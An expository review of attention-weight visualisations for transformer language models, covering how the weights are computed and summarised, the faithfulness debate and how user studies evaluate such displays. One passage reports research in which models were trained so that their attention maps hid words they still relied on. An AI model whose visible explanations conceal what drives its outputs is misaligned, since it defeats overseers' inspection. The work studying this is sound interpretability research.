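# User studies of attention-weight visualisations for understanding transformer language models

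## What does an attention visualisation show?

An attention visualisation displays a transformer's attention weights as shaded words, coloured grids or lines between words. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. As a transformer processes a text, each word position draws information from other positions, and an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much it draws from each one. Researchers use the visualisations to inspect models. Some experimental software also shows them to doctors or lawyers to explain why a model classified or summarised a document the way it did. Finding out whether the visualisations help those readers requires experiments with people, and researchers have long disagreed about whether the weights reveal what drove a prediction. Most readers see the weights as running text with some words shaded, which summarises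 only a small fraction of them.

### How a transformer computes attention weights

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Google model of the same name, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and was later used in several user studies of attention. BERT-base, the smaller version, turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each of which updates every vector with information from the others. Each layer has 12 attention heads that run in parallel. Each head is a complete attention calculation with its own learned parameters, so it produces its own set of weights.

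Self-attention is attention among the tokens of a single text. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, gave the formula:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

A head multiplies the token vectors by three learned matrices to produce the matrices Q, K and V, each with one row per token. A token's row in Q is its query, its row in K is its key, and its row in V is its value. The head uses queries and keys only to set the attention weights, while the values carry the content that moves between positions.

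The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by taking their dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This gives a square grid of scores, in which each token's row holds its score for every token in the text, including itself.

The number d is the length of a query or key vector, 64 in the original transformer. If the vectors' entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so its typical size grows with √d, and dividing by √d cancels this growth. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without the division, the softmax would have extremely small gradients and the network would barely learn.

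Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so every weight is positive and the row sums to 1. Take the sentence "The film was not good", and suppose that for some position the scaled score of "not" is 2.77 higher than the scores of the other four words, which are all equal. Since e to the power 2.77 is about 16, "not" receives a weight of 16/(16 + 4) = 0.80 and each other word receives 1/20 = 0.05. With d = 64, scaling divided the scores by 8, so the gap between the raw scores was about 22. Softmax on those raw scores would have given "not" practically all the weight.

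The head then multiplies the weights by V, so its output for each token is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end and passes them through another learned matrix. It adds the token's earlier vector back in (a residual connection) and runs the result through a small feed-forward network. No attention display shows any of these later steps.

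BERT adds a special token, [CLS], to the start of every input. For classification, the final classifier receives only this token's vector from the last layer. Any information from the words that is used to classify a review as negative must therefore reach that one vector.

### Three ways of drawing the weights

"The film was not good" is seven tokens long, counting the [CLS] token at the start and the separator token at the end. Each head computes 7 × 7 = 49 weights for it, so the 144 heads of BERT-base compute 7,056. For a passage of 128 tokens, they compute about 2.4 million.

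A matrix, the most literal display, has one row and one column per token, and the colour of each cell shows the weight. In *AttViz*, Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues (2020) trace these heat maps to machine translation research, where one axis held the source sentence and the other its translation. A matrix shows every weight in one head, but the reader has to look up words along two edges, and the matrix for the 128-token passage has 16,384 cells.

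Lines between words can show the same information as a heat map. The tokens appear in two columns joined by lines, and a heavier line means a larger weight. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz, an open-source tool whose head view works this way. The attending tokens are on the left, the attended ones are on the right, and each head has its own colour. The user chooses a layer and one or more heads, and can select a single token to see only its lines. A companion view shows every head in the model as a thumbnail. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey, treats line graphs and heat maps as two representations of the same thing, and the choice between them depends on which is easier to read.

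Attention highlights mark each word of a running text in proportion to an attention score, usually with a coloured background. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) also tried varying the brightness of the words and drawing a bar under each one. Highlights suit people who have a document to read and no interest in network architecture. But they can show only one number per word, so someone must first decide how to reduce 7,056 weights to five.

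### From thousands of weights to one score per word

The usual method takes the attention weights in the [CLS] token's row of the last layer and averages them over the heads. Lai, Cai and Tan applied it to BERT in *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (2019), and *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a user study on spotting fake hotel reviews, used the same method. Bhan, Achache and colleagues applied it to DistilBERT, a six-layer relative of BERT, in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol* (2023). Carvallo and colleagues also averaged over the heads of the final layer, in XLNet.

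BERT-base produces 7,056 attention weights for the film sentence. Keeping only the last layer leaves 588, and keeping only the [CLS] row from each head leaves 84. Averaging over the 12 heads leaves seven, and removing the two special tokens leaves five, one to colour each word.

Bhan and colleagues justify using attention weights from the last layer by noting that deep networks form more abstract representations in later layers, but this is also a reason against using them. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "good" has taken in information from the whole sentence through eleven earlier layers. A weight on that position is therefore a weight on the mixture, though the display colours only the word "good". If the model processed the negation in layer 5, when the position of "good" drew heavily on "not", the [CLS] token could later collect the result from the position of "good",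 and the display would leave "not" pale.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested how well attention weights reflect the importance of input words in a small transformer with six layers and eight heads, which they trained to predict whether a sentence's next verb should be singular or plural. In the examples they plotted, the weights were close to uniform above the third layer. They also ranked the input words by how much the model's output changed when they blanked out each one. The last layer's [CLS] weights had an average rank correlation of only 0.29 with that ranking, with wide variation between sentences. Attention rollout, an alternative they propose, multiplies the weight matrices of all the layers together and gives each token's own earlier vector half the weight to approximate the residual connection. Its correlation with the ranking was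 0.71. Rollout helped much less with a DistilBERT model that classified film reviews, where the correlations with input gradients, another measure of word importance, were 0.09 for raw last-layer weights and 0.13 for rollout. Earlier layers can therefore hold much information that the last layer's weights miss, but including them does not guarantee a better score.

Showing only the [CLS] row is the easiest choice to defend, because when the classifier receives only the [CLS] vector, the other rows of the last layer cannot affect the prediction. But this view omits every relation between ordinary words, including the link from "good" to "not", which a matrix or a head view would show. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also cites research in which other tokens and intermediate layers held useful context that the [CLS] vector lacked.

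A visualisation that averages attention weights over heads does not show which head placed the weight or whether the heads agreed. The model itself never averages its heads, but keeps their outputs separate until a learned matrix combines them. Vaswani and colleagues introduced multiple heads because averaging within a single head stops the model from attending to different kinds of information at different positions.

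The recipe also leaves out V. A head passes on weight times value, so a large weight on a short value vector contributes little. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found a milder version of this in BERT-base, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Separator tokens, commas and full stops received very large weights but contributed little because their transformed value vectors were short. For the separator token, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69. Matrices, head views and highlights that show only weights therefore all exaggerate punctuation.

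The designer of a visualisation must also decide how to show words that the tokeniser has split. Lai and colleagues combined the weights of the pieces into one score for the whole word. Unlike averaging, adding the weights favours long and rare words, which are split more often.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two heads in its last layer. If we leave out the special tokens, in the [CLS] row head A puts 0.80 on "not", head B puts 0.80 on "good", and each puts 0.05 on every other word. In a second model, heads C and D both split their weight evenly between "not" and "good".

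| | The | film | was | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Average of A and B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Head C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Head D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Average of C and D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

The two models have the same average attention weights, so their highlights are identical. But in the first model, one head attends to the negation and the other to the adjective, while in the second, both heads attend to both words. A head view would show this difference, with two thick lines in different colours for the first model and four thinner lines for the second.

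Summaries other than the mean keep some of the difference between the two models. The AttViz tool by Škrlj and colleagues also offers the maximum, minimum, standard deviation and entropy over heads. For the word "not", the maximum is 0.80 in the first model and 0.425 in the second, and the standard deviations are 0.53 and 0. Lai and colleagues tried the maximum over heads, and also tried earlier layers, before choosing the average of the final layer. The transformer's design does not make any one summary the correct one.

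Min-max scaling is a common way to prepare the scores for display as colours. It rescales them linearly so that the lowest score in the document becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, used this method for legal editors checking machine-written summaries of court cases. Their model was an older recurrent network with no [CLS] token, so they averaged the attention over the words of the summary instead. They then smoothed the scores over a window of five words, scaled them and displayed them as the opacity of a blue highlight.

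In the film example, min-max scaling turns 0.425 into 1 and 0.05 into 0. A third model might spread its attention almost evenly, with 0.206 each on "not" and "good" and 0.196 on each of the other words. Scaling again gives 1 for "not" and "good" and 0 for the rest, so a difference of 0.01 covers the same range of colour as a difference of 0.375. The scaled values are also the same if the special tokens receive nine tenths of the weight and the five words share the rest in the original proportions. The maximum over heads differed between the first two models, but scaling removes that difference because 0.80 and 0.425 both become 1.

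Min-max scaling gives at least one word in every document full colour, however diffuse the attention was, unless all the document's scores are equal. The shades show only how words rank within a document, so they cannot be compared between documents.

Other scaling choices distort the attention scores in different ways, so participants in any of these studies react to the scaling as well as to the model. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, took the square root of each score before colouring, which makes faint words more visible. A score of 0.425 becomes 0.65 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.22, so the ratio between them shrinks from 8.5 to 1 to about 3 to 1. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* coloured only the ten highest-scoring words, which makes the eleventh look as irrelevant as the last.

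### Three claims a viewer may read into the picture

Someone who sees "not" and "good" in dark blue may conclude that the model placed its attention weight on those words. The picture supports this only for the average over the heads of one layer, where these two positions received more weight from the [CLS] token than the other words did.

An attention weight is an intermediate value in the model's calculation, so it doesn't establish that the two words caused the output. Testing that requires changing the input or the model and seeing whether the prediction changes. The dispute over attention is about how often the weights match the results of such tests.

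Viewers may also take a highlight to mean that the word supports the class the model chose. Attention weights cannot show this because they are never negative, so attention highlights are unsigned, showing strength but not direction. Signed highlights show which class a word supports. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* used both kinds, with shades of blue for attention and, for signed scores, green for "genuine" and red for "deceptive". Signed scores can come from methods such as LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, or SHAP, which divides the prediction among the words by a rule from game theory. Bhan and colleagues set the negative LIME and SHAP scores to zero to compare them with attention, and their participants saw only shades of blue.

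Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested how often the feature with the largest score counts against the model's prediction. They removed that feature and recorded whether the model's confidence in its prediction fell, as it should if the feature had supported the prediction. Sometimes the confidence rose instead. Raw attention was among the worst of the nine explanation methods they compared across six tasks. Their text classifiers were recurrent and convolutional networks with an attention layer, and the only transformers they tested answered questions about images, so the error rates may not apply to BERT. But softmax gives BERT positive attention weights too, so the weights can't show whether a word counted for or against a prediction. If a model ignored the "not" in "The film was not good" and called the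 review positive, its highlights could look the same as those of a model that got it right.

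## Do attention weights show what drove a prediction?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that change the attention weights or the input words and measure the effect on the prediction. These experiments test faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Three papers from 2019 started the dispute over whether attention weights are faithful explanations, and their main results concern recurrent networks, not transformers.

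A recurrent network processes a text word by word and updates a vector, called its state, at each step. The bidirectional LSTM, a common type, processes the text in both directions, so the state at each word also holds information from the words around it. In the simplest recurrent models with attention, a single attention layer gives each state a weight and passes the weighted sum to a classifier. These models don't have multiple heads to average or later attention layers, so their attention weights should be easier to interpret than BERT's.

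### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and that changing them should change the prediction. They trained bidirectional LSTMs with one attention layer to classify film reviews, tweets, news and hospital discharge summaries. Other models answered questions about a text or judged whether one sentence follows from another.

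Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two measures of importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. The average τ with gradients ranged from 0.08 on newsgroup posts about sport to 0.47 on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes. On nearly every dataset, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention.

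When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention weights and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. This suggests that agreement had been lower mainly because the LSTM mixed information between words before the attention layer.

They then changed the trained models' attention weights in two ways. They shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times, and they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the search found weights that hardly overlapped with the originals. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the model gave a score of 0.01 with both. Shuffling that review's weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

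Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in these summaries indicate the diagnosis almost unmistakably, and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

### What alternative weights prove

Suppose a text has three words with values 2, 2 and 0, where a word's value is the score the classifier would give that word's state alone. Attention weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) give 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. Weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) also give 1.6, as does any other way of dividing 0.8 between the first two words.

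This proves that different attention weights can produce the same output. Someone who sees the first word highlighted cannot conclude that it had to get more weight than the second for the output to reach 1.6. The weights still affect the output in this example, because (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) gives only 0.8.

It also does not show that the original weights describe the calculation incorrectly. The table shows the effect of setting one word's weight to zero, starting from the weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and rescaling the other two to sum to 1.

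| | Weight | Value | Output after removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Word 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Word 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 | +0.4 |

Removing word 1 has six times the effect of removing word 2. Under the alternative weights, the ranking is reversed. Each set of weights therefore ranks the two words correctly for its own calculation, even though both calculations produce the same output.

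Words 2 and 3 have the same weight, but removing word 3 has four times the effect, in the opposite direction. Removing a word with weight w changes the output by w/(1 − w) × (output − value), which depends on the word's value as well as its weight. An attention display leaves out the value, and this would be a problem even if there were no alternative weights.

Longer texts leave much more freedom to vary the weights. The IMDb reviews average 179 tokens, and the 179 weights for a review of that length only have to sum to 1 and produce the right score. A search would very likely find alternative weights that do both.

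A recurrent network can also make the values nearly equal. If all three words had the value 1.6, every set of weights would give 1.6. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the debate, describes work by Mohankumar and others, who found that an LSTM's states are often very similar and trained LSTMs to keep them distinct. The resulting attention weights were more faithful, so at least part of the problem came from the states rather than the attention layer.

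### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, regardless of how earlier layers had processed the words. As in the table above, they set a weight to zero, rescaled the rest and ran the classifier again.

They used classifiers that sorted Yahoo questions by topic or predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten classes in each task. Their main model was a recurrent network with attention over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences, and they tested the sentence weights. Removing the most attended sentence changed the predicted class in only 9 to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. This is weak evidence against using attention weights to explain predictions, because a question about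 sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

Comparing the top sentence with a randomly chosen one is more informative. For 8.7% of the Yahoo questions, removing the top sentence changed the decision but removing the random one did not. The reverse happened for 1.3%. So the weights did carry information about the sentences' importance.

Attention did worse when Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared attention with a ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight. For every model with an encoder, the documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Gradients had an advantage because they estimate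 the effect of changing a weight, which is close to what the test measures. But the result still shows that there was often a smaller set of items whose removal changed the decision, which the attention ranking did not find.

The encoder also made a large difference in Serrano and Smith's study. Without one, attention did about as well as gradients or better. With a convolutional encoder, which mixes only neighbouring words, decisions changed after fewer removals than with a recurrent one. They did not test the multi-head attention that transformers use.

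### The reply: train a model that produces the other weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. The component that computes attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each text and never produced a model that would compute the new ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may offer one explanation among several, so finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

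"Attention is not not Explanation" reports four tests on LSTMs with one attention layer, using six of the classification datasets from "Attention is not Explanation". The first test replaced learned attention with equal weights for every word. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. If a model performs just as well without learned attention, shuffling its attention weights is weak evidence about models that need learned attention.

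The second test retrained the same model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights differed widely even between these ordinary runs, which makes the large differences found by the search less impressive.

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to match the original predictions with attention as different as possible from the original's. On IMDb, one such model had very different attention, but its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, and its F1 score was slightly higher (0.906 versus 0.902). Alternative weights can therefore be found without overwriting those of a trained model. But for the same change in predictions, training could not move attention as far in most of these models as the text-by-text search had.

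The fourth test used the attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (film review sentences) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
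| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights guided the simple network best on three datasets and practically tied for best on the fourth. The weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but this does not establish that the LSTM itself relied on those words, as faithfulness requires. Weights chosen by a careful human reader might guide the simple network just as well, and they would show nothing about the LSTM.

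Later work by Pruthi and others, which Bibal and colleagues also review, meets the demand for a properly trained model and shows that the problem extends to BERT. Pruthi's group used datasets in which gendered words such as pronouns were strong clues to the answer, and penalised the models during training for attending to them. The models continued to use these words, but their attention maps no longer showed it. A word that looks pale in an attention map, because it received little attention, may therefore still have driven the prediction. Since the effect required deliberate training, the study does not measure how often ordinary attention maps mislead.

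### What changes in a transformer

Much of the trouble in the 2019 experiments was attributed to an encoder that mixes words before a single attention layer. In a transformer, each attention layer also mixes words before the next layer. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model and compared its [CLS] weights with the effect of blanking out each word. In the first layer, where each position still mostly represents its own word, the average rank correlation was 0.69. It fell to 0.10 in the second layer, was slightly negative in the third and fourth, and was 0.29 in the last.

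Attention rollout tries to show what a single layer's weights leave out by tracing the weights back through the layers. Suppose that in layer 1 of a two-layer model, the position of "good" puts all its weight on "not", and every other position attends only to itself. In layer 2, [CLS] puts all its weight on "good". A display of the last layer would colour "good" and leave "not" white.

Rollout replaces each layer's attention matrix W with 0.5W + 0.5I, where the identity matrix I stands for the residual connection. After layer 1, the position of "good" counts as half "not" and half "good". In layer 2, [CLS] keeps half of its own content and takes the other half from that position. Multiplying the two layers' matrices gives [CLS] a weight of 0.5 on itself and 0.25 each on "not" and "good", so the two words now have the same colour.

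Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each word to [CLS]. Flow matched rollout's large gain over the last layer's raw weights when the methods were compared with the blank-out scores. The gains were smaller when they were compared with gradients, where the raw weights already reached 0.46, rollout 0.54 and flow 0.61.

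Rollout assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, and it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a summary of how attention passes information along, not as an exact account of how the model's vectors change. Rollout also ignores the output, so it produces the same picture whether the question is why a review scored high on "positive" or low on "negative". *AtMan* (2023) points this out and reports poor results for rollout in a text-generating model. On a question-answering dataset, an adapted version of rollout found the relevant text with an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which alters the attention and measures the effect on the output.

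Another fix is to account for the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each vector by its attention weight and measured the length of the result. They found that BERT reduces the influence of common words, separators and punctuation by giving them shorter vectors. A word's frequency had almost no rank correlation with its average attention weight (0.06), but rarer words had clearly longer vectors (0.75). An attention display therefore leaves out much of the difference between function words and informative ones. The weighted length also produced better word alignments in a German–English translation model than raw attention weights, which had given noisy matches.

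Adjusting attention for vector length still ignores direction, and a long vector may point in a direction that hardly affects the result. *Contribution Weights* (2026) combines the attention weight with the vector's direction and relative length. When the researchers removed tokens from mathematical word problems, this score predicted the damage to the model's performance better than raw attention or length-adjusted attention, at every removal rate and in every model they tried.

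A model can also behave differently when its attention weights are almost the same. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model's attention when it was told not to use a certain word. In the difficult cases, the words "Do not" received an average weight of 0.006 both when the model obeyed and when it failed. The forbidden word in the instruction received 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. A reader could not have predicted from a display of these weights which instructions the model would follow.

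### The case for other attribution methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should try to make attention a better explanation. They noticed that the usual goal of papers in the debate was to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user was a model developer who needs a faithful answer. Feature attribution methods, which score each input word's contribution, are designed for this purpose.

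Gradient × input multiplies the gradient for each word by the word's input vector. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through each layer. Occlusion removes a word and measures how the prediction changes.

These methods usually cover the whole calculation from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point along the way. Computing a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass, so convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients instead.

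Their argument applies only to this purpose and this user. They accept that attention could be a useful explanation for someone with a different goal, and that studying what attention does inside a model is worthwhile. They also acknowledge that attribution methods can be unreliable, and that one score per word is a very narrow explanation.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, gave the argument a mathematical basis. They analysed a classifier with one layer of multi-head attention and no residual connections, and derived what gradients and LIME would report. With a single head and a long text, LIME's score for a word that occurs once is approximately

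3/2 × (a·s − a′·s′)

Here a is the word's attention weight and s is the final layer's score for the word's value vector. a′ and s′ are the same quantities after LIME replaces the word with an "unknown" token. Attention highlights show only a. If s is zero, the word contributes nothing to the weighted sum however much attention it gets, and if s is negative, the word counts against the positive class.

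The exact gradient contains the attention weight, which helps explain why attention and gradients often partly agree. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME are more informative than attention weights alone. They warn that their formulas may not apply directly to deeper models.

### Combining attention with gradients

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, tested both approaches on BERT. They ranked the words in each text, masked the top 10, 20 and 50%, and measured how far the model's output for its class fell. A larger fall means the ranking found more important words.

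| Ranking | SST-2 (film review sentences) | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from [CLS] | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention from [CLS] × gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention alone did clearly better than chance but clearly worse than SHAP. When Eggen and colleagues multiplied each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, ignoring negative gradients, the results were similar to SHAP's on SST-2, better on IMDb and somewhat worse on AG News. This method also took much less computation, since it needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas SHAP runs the model on many masked versions of the text. The attention scores were averaged over all layers and heads, so the figures do not apply exactly to the usual last-layer highlights. Using gradients also brings the method close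 to what Bastings and Filippova recommended.

### Which yardstick?

None of the attribution methods provides a ground truth. Bibal and colleagues report a study by Neely and others in which LIME, integrated gradients and several other methods agreed only slightly with one another on LSTM and DistilBERT classifiers. Neely's group concluded that methods should not be judged by whether they agree with each other. This weakens Jain and Wallace's correlation results, which even their critics had accepted. However, Jain and Wallace themselves had warned against treating gradients as ground truth.

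Removal tests also have problems, because a text with missing words is unlike anything the model saw in training. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested how much this matters in seven text-generating models by comparing the top fifth of words from each method with 50 random sets of the same size. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the top words from Llama 3.2's attention beat 86% of the random sets when the researchers deleted all the other words. When they replaced the other words with words from other texts instead, the top words beat only 43%, which is worse than chance.

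Basu and Chakraborty's results do not consistently favour gradients either. When they deleted words from short film reviews, attention beat a gradient method in all seven models, although its own win rates were only 45 to 68%. Across English tasks, almost a third of the explanations did worse than random words in the deletion test, and most of these came from gradients. They did not test SHAP or LIME, so their comparison does not contradict the BERT results above.

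### The strongest claim on each side

The critics' strongest claim is that an attention map alone cannot establish that a word drove a prediction. A weight's effect depends on the value vector it multiplies and on all later computation, so the claim holds without the evidence from gradient correlations or overwritten weights. Pruthi's group trained models whose attention weights hid a word the model relied on. The critics are right about transformer displays that show one layer's weights averaged over heads.

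The defenders' strongest claim is that attention weights carry information about what a model does, and that how much they carry depends on the model and the task. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments by Vashishth and others, who found that changing the weights had little effect when a recurrent model classified a single text. Changing them substantially reduced performance in translation, in tasks that compare two texts, and in models built on self-attention. The finding that different weights give the same prediction may therefore apply less to transformers than to the LSTMs in which researchers first observed it. The drop in performance shows that a model depends on attention, but not that one averaged weight per word describes what the attention did.

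Attention weights are better supported as a description of a model's general behaviour than as an explanation of a single prediction. The review cites studies in which particular heads in BERT consistently linked verbs to their objects or nouns to their determiners, and in which groups of heads in GPT-2 attended to particular parts of speech. Researchers found these patterns by examining individual heads over many sentences, which is possible with a head view but not with averaged highlights.

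## What can a user study show about such a display?

A user study records what people do or say when they use a display, whereas the experiments described so far needed no participants. People may like a display or perform well with it even if it misrepresents the model, so what a study shows depends heavily on what the researchers measured and what they compared the display with.

### Five measures

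| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | They change the model or the input and check whether the effect matches the display | The display reflects what produced the output |
| Plausibility | They ask people how convincing the display looks, or compare it with words that people marked | The display matches what people expect |
| Perceived helpfulness | They ask people how useful the display was | People believe that it helps them |
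| Task performance | They record people's accuracy or speed at a task of their own | The display helps with that task |
| Simulatability | They ask people to predict the model's output | The display helps people anticipate the model |

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often confuse faithfulness with plausibility. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst possible outcome.

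Task performance needs a named task. Highlights that help someone label film reviews may be useless for spotting the model's mistakes.

### The argument against human judgement

Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. Spelled out, their argument has three steps:

1. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, a person has to know how the model reached its output.
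2. People do not know this, because if they understood the model, they would not need the explanation.
3. People can therefore judge only whether the explanation looks convincing, which is its plausibility.

They apply the same reasoning to answer keys made by people. Annotators who mark the words that justify a label are marking what a model should use. A display that matches their marks is plausible, but the model may have used something else.

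Jacovi and Goldberg also reject user performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Suppose the model gives each review one of two labels and is right about 80% of the time. A user who accepts the label when content words are highlighted, and reverses it when punctuation is highlighted, will get every review right. The highlights are useful to the user but contain no information about which words the model used.

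The best reply to the objection that people do not know how the model reached its output is that a researcher can train the model to rely on a known cue. The participants still do not know the cause, but the researcher does and can check their conclusions against it.

### Models with a planted cause

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a cue, such as a text tag or a striped pattern, to the training images of one class. To check that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched. They treated a model as reliant on the cue if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10%.

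Two hundred participants rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw an explanation, such as a heat map from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. When the model relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with heat maps, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible cues. The heat maps made people more doubtful, but participants rejected the model only when they had been warned and saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names.

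Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a classifier on birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. It classified the backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy, and the heat maps emphasised the backgrounds. But when 54 people judged dog-breed models, some still recommended the one that relied on a planted cue. That model's median rating was 2 with two of the heat-map methods and 3 with the third.

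The reply to Jacovi and Goldberg therefore works, but it changes what the participants contribute. A computer can check whether a heat map marks the planted cue, but participants are needed to find out whether people notice the cue and draw the right conclusion from it. People can still make mistakes when the cause is known. The heat maps in the 2022 study often marked the tag in models that ignored it, so a participant who was looking for the tag could have wrongly concluded that the model relied on it.

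Planted cues can also be more blatant than anything in ordinary data. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted cues in text and deliberately chose less extreme ones whose effect was known. Even when the cause is known, plausibility is not a good guide to faithfulness. In the planted-cue experiments of *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), changes to training made explanations more plausible but improved their faithfulness less consistently.

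### The trouble with showing only correct predictions

Numerical ratings in the text of reviews are a known shortcut for sentiment classifiers. Suppose a model relies entirely on them and correctly labels "Dull and far too long. 2/10" as negative. If a display highlights "dull", participants asked to label the review find the word at once and answer faster than they would with plain text.

The faster answers don't prove anything about the model, because a program that highlighted words from a list of sentiment terms, without access to the model, would have helped just as much. If the study includes only reviews that the model classified correctly, then the highlighted word, the true label and the model's prediction all agree, so participants cannot tell whether the model used the word.

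A sentiment model might wrongly label the review "I expected a 10/10 film, but it was dull" as positive because of "10/10". A display that highlights "dull" would help participants label the review but hide the reason for the model's mistake. A faithful display would highlight "10/10" and might well slow participants down. A study of labelling speed could therefore rank the unfaithful display above the faithful one. To distinguish the two, researchers could ask participants what the model would predict if the rating were missing.

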